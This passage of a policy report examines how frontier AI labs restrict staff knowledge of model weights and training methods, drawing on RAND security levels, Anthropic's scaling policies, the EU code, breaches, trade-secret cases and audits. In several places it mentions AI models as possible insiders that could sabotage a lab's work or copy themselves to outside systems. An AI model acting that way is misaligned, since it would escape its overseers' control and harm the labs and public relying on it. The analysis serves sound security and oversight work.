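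Aschenbrenner based his guess that DeepMind had the best security of any AI lab on Google's infrastructure. Good infrastructure makes compartments easier to enforce, but somebody at DeepMind would still have to decide to create them. Sharing systems with Google may even increase the number of people who could reach Gemini's weights. If Google's administrators maintain the machines that hold the weights, a strict rule inside DeepMind protects them only as well as Google controls its administrators.

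### Why the companies write so little about ideas

Anthropic and OpenAI have both explained how employees get permission to access model weights, but neither has explained in these documents how they get permission to learn about compute multipliers.

Amodei offered one reason in 2023, when he told Patel that labs have to do much of their security work quietly. A detailed description of a lab's compartments would certainly help a spy. It would reveal which projects the company values most and perhaps who works on them, and therefore whom to recruit. A description of a bandwidth limit gives away less, because the thief still has to get the weights past it. (Anthropic kept the number to itself anyway.)

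This is a good reason to keep the details secret, but a poor reason to omit the rule altogether. The U.S. Army explains its need-to-know procedure on its public website without disclosing the secrets it protects. Amodei described Anthropic's rule on a podcast in 2023. If that was safe, the company could have included a paragraph about it in 2025.

Another possibility is that the companies have few compartments to describe. Reuters' account of a repository that exposed unrelated projects fits this, as does French-Owen's memory of a company where people moved to whatever work looked promising. Unlike security keys, compartments slow down research, so a lab racing its competitors might set up only one or two.

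Another, more mundane explanation probably accounts for more of the pattern. Companies write these documents largely to meet requirements, and the requirements are about weights. Anthropic's report covers the theft of weights because it sets out how the company met a standard for preventing it. The regulation that Amodei now proposes would lead to more documents about weights. According to Deutscher, Amodei wants auditors to simulate attacks to test how well labs protect their weights.

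This emphasis is sensible. Anthropic points out that a thief could run a stolen model without the company's monitoring or safeguards. That would endanger the public immediately. The theft of an idea mainly hurts the company that had it, at least until a rival builds something with it, so it belongs less naturally in a document about public safety.

Recruitment may also influence which restrictions companies publicize. In his November essay, Amodei says that candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Two-party control over a dangerous model might attract a thoughtful researcher, but a rule against asking colleagues what they are working on is harder to advertise.

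OpenAI wrote its March 2025 post as a general account of its security, and no standard limited it to model weights. The post doesn't mention tenting, though according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had already tented o1 by then. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI left out a real restriction on what its staff could know, so a similar silence from Anthropic or Google DeepMind would be weak evidence that they have no such restriction.

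It also wouldn't be evidence that they have many. The companies could clarify much of this without naming projects or people. Anthropic has published the share of its staff who work on security. It could also publish the share who know every compute multiplier, since that figure would be of little use to a spy without the names.

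## What safety frameworks and security standards require

A safety framework describes what a company should do once its models reach a certain level of capability, and a security standard describes the measures needed to stop a certain class of attacker. Both are weak evidence of what a company does today. For example, a lab can publish a strict rule for models that automate AI research but need not apply it until it has such a model. However, companies sometimes mention existing arrangements in passing. The best written evidence that Anthropic compartmentalizes information is probably a clause about which employees may read its risk reports.

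### RAND's levels for model weights

Much of the discussion of AI security uses the five levels that RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, or not aiming at this company in particular |
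| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of the handful of operations they give top priority |

RAND describes SL5, its highest level, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

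SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, so a lab at SL2 does not claim to be secure against its own engineers. The definitions don't mention an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service, but such an employee presumably falls under SL4 or SL5, which cover attacks by states.

In a newsletter about the report, RAND highlighted steps that labs could take right away, including authorizing fewer people to access the weights, setting up insider threat programs, and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks. The first of these is the closest to need-to-know, but it applies only to the weights.

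No lab is known to have had its security level certified, so outsiders have had to guess. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company met SL3, but offered no evidence about any particular lab. If Belfield was right, no frontier lab in 2024 could rely on its defences against a disgruntled employee. In a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4, though she said none of this was publicly stated.

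### RAND's levels for ideas

The 2024 scale covers only weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a scale for algorithmic secrets, with five "insight security levels" (ISL1 to ISL5) that correspond to the same five classes of attacker. A lab has to protect its weights to an appropriate level first and then add the measures for algorithmic secrets. The two levels needn't match, so a lab that thinks spies mostly want its weights might reasonably choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets.

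ISL1 adds almost nothing to ordinary office security. Need-to-know sharing starts at ISL2, where teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. RAND describes this as an informal practice, although its measures for the level also include authorization lists for compartments, which sound fairly formal. A lab at ISL2 also controls which of its secrets go into its own models' training data and has a set procedure for staff who leave.

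Formal compartments begin at ISL3. The lab records which compartments exist, gives them codewords, has staff sign a separate nondisclosure agreement for each, and monitors what passes between compartments. Its login systems enforce the boundaries. Researchers can't work on their own devices or plug in external drives, and software watches for unusual behaviour.

At ISL4, staff have to report relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. They also have to take holidays, because whoever covers for them may notice something odd. Two people must be present when anyone accesses the most sensitive ideas. The lab is not allowed to use AI coding assistants that run outside its own systems, which might be less of a problem for a company that makes its own assistants.

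ISL4 also includes "canary traps", which are deliberate pieces of misinformation. If a lab gives each person who knows a secret a slightly different false detail, it can identify a leaker from the version that appears in the press. Access records alone can't identify the leaker. But the trap gives researchers false information about their own project, so the lab would have to choose details that nobody relies on.

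ISL4 and ISL5 may require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping and background checks that meet government standards. RAND says a lab might need a government's help with some of this and should start planning years ahead.

The need-to-know rule that Amodei described in 2023 matches one of the measures in ISL2. OpenAI's reported restrictions on o1 had at least one feature of ISL3, formal admission to the project. But the shared repository that Reuters described would fall short of ISL2 for any sensitive project that unrelated staff could look up in it. A lab can evidently be at different levels for different secrets, which a single rating for the whole company would hide.

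The scale is based on a literature review and the judgement of 20 specialists, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not test any lab against it. They let each company decide which ideas deserve protection, so a lab could apply the framework faithfully and conclude that none of its ideas needs more than ISL1.

### The insiders in Anthropic's 2025 policy

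The two-party authorization and bandwidth limits that Anthropic described in May 2025 implement its ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for "AI Safety Level"). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that month, set out the standard and required it for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

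Under the standard, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It counted criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees and state programs that carry out broad, untargeted attacks among those attackers. It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

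A footnote then put many of the employees out of scope. It defined a "basic" insider risk as one from somebody with no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process model weights, and a "sophisticated" insider risk as one from somebody who had such access or could request it. Anthropic promised robust controls against the basic kind but excluded the sophisticated kind, along with any insider compromised by a state.

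The labels "sophisticated" and "basic" are misleading because they describe a person's access rather than their skill. A junior engineer counts as sophisticated if allowed to request two hours of access to the model weights, while an expert programmer on an unrelated team counts as basic. Two-party authorization restrains most of the people the standard left out. Anthropic therefore had a control for them, but did not promise in its policy that the control would be good enough.

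Until that month the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to bypass the public model's safeguards than to steal the weights. Few employees could steal the weights. For automated research, the danger was that the AI itself might sabotage the company's work, which doesn't require theft.

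This argument is reasonable but limited, because a single thief could post the weights online for anyone to download. The timing also looks bad, since Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it. It is unclear from the policy whether Anthropic did so because it couldn't meet the original standard or because it had only just worked through the details.

The policy also called for "weight access minimization", which matches RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Anthropic expected the standard to require the work of roughly 5–10% of its employees, and it reported 5.2% that May. Anthropic had to plan audits, including independent checks of its threat model and tests by well-known outside hackers, and share the results with management. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy,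 decided whether the company had met the standard. Their decision and the report supporting it then went to the board.

### The dispute over compliance

A public argument centred on the exclusion of insiders. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka argued that a company's weights are no safer than the data centres that hold them. Anthropic runs its models on machines belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at those three companies. Habryka argued that such a team could get physical access to the machines with a senior executive's support, so Anthropic was probably in breach of its policy.

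Jason Clinton replied that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments without exception, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka later relayed a brief message in which Clinton said the May change excluding sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, also argued that the threat was out of scope. He thought "insider" naturally covers anyone with authorized access, including people at a partner company, and cited a US government definition that seemed to support him. He doubted that any of the three companies had staff whose job was to steal from its partners.

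Habryka objected that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. On that reading, the exclusion would cover perhaps 50 to 100 people. He estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it extended to everyone at the partners with access to the machines. Karnofsky disagreed, expecting it to cover fewer outsiders than Anthropic has staff, because he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights themselves. The policy refers more broadly to access to "systems that process model weights", and Karnofsky admitted he wasn't sure why, even after asking around.

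The two readings imply very different risks. If each person had a 0.1% chance per year of being willing to take the weights (the made-up rate from the invented firm), the chance that at least one person would be willing in a given year would be about 7% among 75 people and about 92% among 2,500. A willing person could still fail, and Karnofsky guessed that people without authorized access would find the theft quite difficult.

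Habryka has the better case on the wording, because the footnote that defines insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", an odd place for a rule about Microsoft's executives. His factual claim is much harder to judge. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he accepted that Anthropic couldn't publish the details that would refute him. He also thought the original promise had been unrealistically ambitious, so his complaint was partly that Anthropic should have promised less.

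The argument was entirely about weights, but it is relevant to compartmentalization because it shows how much can depend on an undefined word. If two people who have read the policy closely can disagree by a factor of 30 about how many people are insiders, a lab's general statement that it "protects against insider threats" conveys very little.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates the company's own commitments, which apply whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Security at roughly RAND's SL4 is only a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. The earlier policy had required a comparable standard, ASL-4, for more capable models.

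Anthropic also stopped listing required controls for future models, an approach it found "overly rigid". It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. This leaves room for better measures nobody has thought of yet, but it makes a broken promise harder to identify. Habryka could accuse the company of a breach in 2025 because the policy named corporate espionage teams.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. They think it weakened its commitment to adding stronger protections later, although the old policy already let it relax its standards if competitors did. They also report Karnofsky's claim that security at SL5 isn't currently possible. They welcome the new reports and goals but complain that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own performance. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits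 to commitments the company wouldn't keep.

Anthropic's new policy is much stricter about insiders than the old one, but only in its recommendations. It recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" could not do much to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards should restrict everyone, including the chief executive. In 2025 the company treated any engineer who could request access to the model-weight systems as out of scope.

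Anthropic recommends "strong internal compartmentalization" as one safeguard to stop employees from using a powerful model for forbidden purposes, not to limit what they know about training. Elsewhere in the same document, it recommends compartmentalization to limit what AI systems can sabotage.

The company added a promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor that finds a clearly better way to reduce the main risks at similar cost. This will probably have little effect on how the company restricts knowledge among its staff, because a competitor that compartmentalizes well is unlikely to explain how it does so.

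### Clearance levels at Anthropic

Anthropic's rules on who can read its internal reports are better evidence of compartmentalization than its security standard. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the company promised to share summaries of its assessments with "regular-clearance staff" after removing highly sensitive information, and to give a smaller group a fuller version. The term "regular-clearance" implies that some employees had a higher clearance than others.

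It fits an earlier plan for ASL-3 security, which Anthropic described in an October 2024 entry on its web page of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The plan includes "multiple clearance levels" and rules for employee access to sensitive data, "including training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings that control a training run). It also includes several tiers of compartments, based on the type of asset, to limit the damage from attacks and insiders.

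This is Anthropic's clearest published statement that it meant to compartmentalize ideas as well as weights. But the plan was non-binding, and Anthropic wrote that "many" of its measures were already in place without saying which ones. When the company described its finished ASL-3 controls the following May, the closest measure it mentioned was role-based access with least privilege. That month's policy refers to regular-clearance staff, which suggests that at least the clearance levels existed by then.

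In February 2026 Anthropic promised to share its new Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with all regular-clearance staff and without redactions. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, at least 200 employees instead get the complete report, and everyone else with regular clearance gets one with minimal redactions. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that some information might be sensitive enough to merit "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows.

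In this official document, Anthropic applies the word to what its own staff may know and gives a reason. This new rule seems to cover at least partly the kind of secret Amodei had in mind, because Anthropic redacts the public version of these reports partly to protect its training methods. The new rule is also modest, since the figure of 200 is a minimum and is larger than the company's whole staff in August 2023, when Amodei described the need-to-know rule. In the changelog, Anthropic says only that there "may be" such information, so the new rule might have withheld very little so far.

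The change weakens a safeguard. Anthropic had presented sharing complete reports with many employees as a check on itself, since they could object if the public version left out something important, and fewer employees can now do so. Anthropic may have kept the minimum at 200 for this reason, and it plans for outside reviewers to read full reports in some circumstances.

### Anthropic's security projects

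Since February 2026 the policy has also required a public list of goals. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these goals as subject to change and reports the company's progress on them. All full-time employees receive the unredacted version, so the company is evidently less worried about staff knowing its security plans than about them knowing some of the contents of the Risk Reports.

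One of Anthropic's early goals was to start one to three ambitious security research projects by 1 April 2026. *Previous goals* (2026) lists the candidates, which included a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles and "an attempt to identify our most valuable algorithmic IP" and find a way to protect it better.

Anthropic chose neither. It started one project to simulate research under extreme security and another to prove which model had produced a given output. The archive doesn't rule out work on algorithmic secrets at the company outside this program. But the candidate list suggests that in early 2026, two and a half years after Amodei's interview, Anthropic didn't yet have a settled list of the ideas most worth protecting. This doesn't contradict what he told Patel, because a company can restrict each compute multiplier to the people who need it without ranking the multipliers.

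The simulated research environment was meant to reproduce, on a very small scale, work on isolated networks with limited remote connections and matching physical security. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September, to free people for more basic security work. It already doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

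In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project. It had built prototype environments to find out how much productivity would suffer, but had put little effort into physical security. It had also listed the controls it would need and started putting them into production. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It did not publish the effect on productivity. That figure would have been useful, because outsiders have little evidence on how much strict security slows research.

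The second project produced a working prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, to defend against someone secretly replacing or altering a model. While building it, Anthropic started adding digital signatures to all its internal model traffic, and these caught one rare, harmless glitch. Neither the prototype nor the signatures limit what staff know.

Anthropic's goal of an "eyes on everything" state has more bearing on insiders. The company wants to keep complete, central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. As of 19 October 2026, this was still a goal, with a target date of 1 January 2027.

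Such records would make it easier to catch an employee who collected secrets from other teams. They could also undermine the compartments they are supposed to protect, because a person who could read the whole log, or the AI that analyses it, might piece together a recipe that the company had divided up. Anthropic would need to restrict the log at least as tightly as its most sensitive project, and it hasn't said in its public roadmap whether it will.

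Anthropic's largest remaining security goal is a long list of improvements to internal systems, due by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of its data centres to the list, because it had begun building more of its own. Building them should eventually reduce its dependence on the partners Habryka was worried about.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the EU code

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous and recommends a security level from RAND's scale for each. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google DeepMind recommends these levels for the whole industry, and its own adoption of them depends partly on what other labs do.

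That version adds little about staff access beyond what the RAND levels imply. The original framework of May 2024 was more specific. At one of its levels, people outside the core research team would need a business reason to access a model's raw weights on their own. This resembles a need-to-know rule, but for weights rather than ideas. The framework described a step Google DeepMind might take later, so it is not evidence that the company had taken it.

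OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 around two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Models that reached High required security controls of a matching standard, and OpenAI listed least-privilege access and independent security audits among these controls. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical models and promised to halt their development until it had. In August 2026, it announced that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold in hacking.

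Least privilege doesn't cover what a researcher hears in conversation, so the reported rules on o1 went further than this framework did.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it. Its chapter on safety and security requires each signatory to state which attackers it is defending against, which must include insiders. Signatories may give access to unreleased weights only to people who need it, and must run background checks on employees and contractors who have that access or could reasonably get it. The code also treats AI models as possible insiders that might copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage the company's work.

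A signatory may replace these measures with others that achieve the same purpose. The chapter's detailed access rules concern weights, and a researcher who knows a valuable training method but has no access to the weights might not need a background check.

| Text | Asset covered | Insiders covered | Need-to-know by name? | Must compliance be shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's weight levels (2024) | Weights | Disgruntled employees, from SL3 | Advises fewer people with access | No |
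| RAND's levels for ideas (2026) | Algorithmic secrets | Careless and disloyal staff | Yes, from ISL2 | No |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (2025) | Mainly weights | Employees who can't get access to weight systems | No, but asks for minimal access to weights | To its own leadership and board |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (2026) | Mainly weights and the use of models | All staff up to the chief executive, as a recommendation | No, but names compartmentalization | In Risk Reports, partly public |
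| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Weights | Those covered by the RAND level | No | Mainly inside the company |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Mainly models and their weights | Staff in general, through least privilege | No | Mainly inside the company |
| EU code (2025) | Mainly unreleased weights | Employees, contractors and AI models | No, but limits weight access to those who need it | To the EU's AI Office |

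Only RAND's 2026 report explicitly calls for need-to-know, and no company has to follow it. The other texts are mostly about protecting models, so a lab could comply with all of them while letting its entire research staff know every compute multiplier. A lab that guards its ideas closely could still violate some of them, for example by skipping a background check on an administrator who manages the weights.

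The EU code creates the strongest duty to show compliance, because signatories must describe their security to a public authority. Those descriptions should cover who can access the weights and how the company vets those people, but they might not cover who knows the training recipe unless the company volunteers that information.

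## Breaches, court cases and outside checks

Evidence from breaches and trials is valuable because the companies had much less control over it than over their own security documents. It also often concerns ideas and internal files, which those documents barely cover. However, it is skewed towards failures, because there is nothing to prosecute when a restriction works.

### The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

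In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. The New York Times first reported the breach publicly in July 2024, in an article carried by The Star that relied on two unnamed people familiar with the incident.

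The theft exposed some of OpenAI's ideas but not its weights. It is less clear how valuable the ideas were. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* says the intrusion is not believed to have exposed any training data, algorithms or results. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with a theft of design details, though both could be true if employees were describing their work in general terms. If an employee wrote that one approach had worked better than another, the post would contain no algorithm but could still save a rival months of experiments.

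OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. According to ITPro, the board was also told that month. The executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. ITPro's article does not explain how they reached that view.

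The public learned of the intrusion about 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people talked to a newspaper. Other labs may have had similar intrusions that nobody has described. A security specialist quoted by ITPro thought this one was probably not unique, but offered no evidence.

The incident shows that OpenAI's staff discussed the design of its models on a forum that an intruder could read. The article doesn't give the number of people who could use the forum. If it was open to the whole company, an intruder could have read it through any employee's account.

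Once the invented firm from the first section has divided its recipe, a hacker who breaks into a randomly chosen account gets none of the five secrets 91.2% of the time, one of them 8.5% of the time and the whole recipe 0.3% of the time. A competent hacker, though, would go after a senior researcher or an administrator.

The intrusion came more than a year before OpenAI reportedly began to tighten its rules, so it is decent evidence of what security was like at the company before then, but not evidence that tenting failed. It was also the background to Aschenbrenner's complaint to the board. Some of the weakness seems to have lasted, since Hacktron's researchers used one employee's account to reach the shared code repository in 2026.

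The stakes also seemed lower then. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the newspaper that the company's latest technology probably wouldn't be hugely harmful to society if someone else had it. Less than a year later, Anthropic adopted its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

### Linwei Ding and Google

US law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it is valuable partly because others don't know it. This definition applies in both criminal and civil cases. Therefore, when prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets about AI, they had to describe how Google had protected those secrets.

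Ding joined Google in May 2019. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

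The indictment describes guards, cameras, doors that opened only to staff badges, two-step sign-in and software that logged data transfers. According to the indictment, Google also limited certain sensitive information to employees whose duties related to it. This amounts to a need-to-know rule, and it is more specific than anything Google DeepMind has published about who may see its research.

Ding's job included writing software for Google's AI data centres, and the company had given him access to confidential information about them, so the need-to-know rule did not stop him. Such a rule reduces the number of people who could steal a secret, but it does not restrain those who are given access.

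A limit on outgoing data would not have helped either. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, or 0.06% of the 10-gigabyte daily cap used as an example in the first section. Even if every page were a one-megabyte image, they would use only a fifth of that cap. Spread over a year, they come to about eight pages per working day, which is hard to distinguish from an engineer saving things to read later.

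Monitoring should have had a better chance of stopping the theft, because Ding copied the files to a personal account. Prosecutors could date the copying quite precisely, so records of it must have survived. But Google's logs were evidently more useful for reconstructing the theft than for interrupting it, since Ding was arrested in March 2024, eleven months after the copying ended.

The Department of Justice announced four counts of trade-secret theft against Ding in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, and prosecutors expanded the case in February 2025. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

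Only half of that verdict still stands. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft counts but threw out all seven espionage counts, because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, written the day after the verdict, still describes him as convicted of both, as will any summary based on it. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities linked to one of its investors. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing his conviction.

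According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That description helped Ding against the espionage charges, but it reflects poorly on Google's security. If a disorganized thief could take thousands of pages over most of a year, a trained one could presumably do better.

The case reveals less about compartmentalization at Google DeepMind, because Ding worked for Google and the files described the chips, hardware and software that its data centres use to train large models. The files did not include model weights or, as far as the public record shows, training methods. A research team at Google DeepMind could have looser rules than the data-centre engineers had, or much tighter ones.

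### When companies sue

A company that sues over a stolen trade secret has to allege that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret, so its lawyers have a motive to mention every lock, password and confidentiality agreement. The complaint can therefore be far more detailed than a corporate blog post, but it is written to persuade a judge that the company was careful.

A firm can meet the "reasonable" standard without having very good security. Companies of all kinds state in trade-secret complaints that they limit access to employees who need it, and this is true whether a company shares a file with 20 people or with everyone in engineering. The defendant's reply may be more informative, because the defendant benefits from showing how many people could open the file.

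xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought two suits of this kind in 2025. In August it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI, which it accused of hiring xAI's staff to get at its secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new version. The main problem was that xAI had described what departing employees did without showing that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong. The ruling therefore didn't test how well xAI restricts knowledge among its own staff, and anything xAI pleads on that subject remains its own word.

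OpenAI has since made a similar accusation in a case that Apple brought against it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) describes a filing of 14 October 2026, in which OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. The employee had come from Apple and returned there after six months at OpenAI. Apple replied the same day that it could not find any confidential OpenAI information. The court has made no findings.

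OpenAI says that some of the files left the company on 2 June 2026, the employee's last day, and that it learned of the conduct through a forensic investigation arising from Apple's lawsuit. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's monitoring apparently missed the conduct at the time, and the company might not have looked for it without the suit. Departing employees are an obvious risk, and RAND's second level for protecting ideas includes a procedure for staff who leave among its basic measures.

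The files were about hardware, including manufacturing data, supplier information and standards for cosmetic finishes. OpenAI may watch its research documents more closely. But the employee had been there for only six months, which seems a short time to gain legitimate access to so many confidential files about a secret product, though an engineer working on the device might well have needed them all.

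### The device behind the television

The most serious accusation against an employee of a frontier lab concerns recording conversations rather than taking files. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that around 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of installing it two days earlier. He was arrested on 9 October, after OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers. The Free Press Journal incorrectly reported that the arrest came before the dismissals.

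Prosecutors say the meetings in that room often covered proprietary research, product plans and technical progress. In the invented firm, three people know all five secrets, and they would probably use a meeting room for executives. A recorder there could capture all five, even if the company had carefully divided them among lower-level staff.

Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend its meetings. Yet *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that security cameras captured him going in and later checking behind the television. OpenAI had reportedly put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms by 2025. It is unclear from public accounts of the case whether this room had no scanner or had one that didn't keep him out.

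Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Network controls can't detect a photograph of a screen, so limiting which files a person can open is one of the few defences against it.

None of this is proven. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and prosecutors have not said why he might have wanted the recordings. They say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him to an AI venture. His lawyers argue that he was about to become a US citizen, and that he had bought his family's tickets to Saudi Arabia for paternity leave before the alleged installation. A judge refused to release him in October. By 24 November he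 was due to leave custody on a $1 million bond (Compton, 2026, *Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI executive conference room to be freed*). Prosecutors have since asked for his return to custody (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

The device's contents were encrypted, so it is unclear what, if anything, it captured. OpenAI has a reason to stress the device's sophistication, since that makes the lapse look less embarrassing. Still, finding it within about two days is rather good. Anthropic had listed regular sweeps for surveillance equipment in the security plans it published in October 2024, so at least one lab had considered this kind of attack.

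### What the certificates cover

OpenAI pays outside auditors to check some of its security. Its *Security & privacy* page lists a SOC 2 Type 2 examination and several ISO certificates, which large customers often ask for before buying software.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria for areas such as security and confidentiality. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, rather than whether they existed on one day. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To certify a company, an auditor confirms that it has a proper process for finding and handling risks, within a scope the company defines.

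OpenAI's SOC 2 examination covers its API (the service through which developers use its models) and its ChatGPT products for business. Its ISO 27001 certificate covers the systems that support the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Both give customers some assurance, but neither scope description mentions research code, training methods or internal discussion, so there is no reason to think the auditors asked who at OpenAI knows an unpublished technique.

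OpenAI is also certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. The certificate covers its "consumer and business AI products and models". A management system for models could touch on who has access to them, but the standard is mostly about responsible development and use. Another badge on the page, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is for a self-assessment.

The examinations might still reveal some weaknesses in research security by accident. If researchers and product engineers sign in through the same system, an auditor who tests it for ChatGPT also tests part of what protects the research. That would provide evidence about how well the system keeps outsiders out, but wouldn't show whether one research team can read another's documents.

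### The case for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes reading too much into such certificates as an "abstraction error", which means examining one part of a company and drawing conclusions about the whole. If a lab protects its customers' data well but not its trade secrets, a buyer who sees its SOC 2 report could easily and wrongly conclude that the company "has good security".

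One proposal is for independent auditors to examine whole companies, including how they protect information, with access to non-public material such as training processes, governance records and staff interviews. The interviews are most relevant to compartmentalization, because system settings don't show what people know.

Their proposal has four levels of assurance. The first describes the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, so a lab could probably exaggerate how strictly it compartmentalizes information today without being caught.

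An auditor who learns a lab's secrets is another person who might leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarize documents that are too sensitive to share. The first suggestion applies compartmentalization to the auditors. They also point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers, although an auditor who remembers a training method can do more harm than one who remembers a revenue figure.

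The paper's summary gives theft of a model and of user data as its examples of information-security risk. Protecting ideas isn't the main focus, so an auditor could follow the proposal and still spend little time on algorithmic secrets. Brundage also works for AVERI, an organization set up to promote this kind of auditing, and as might be expected, he thinks there should be more of it.

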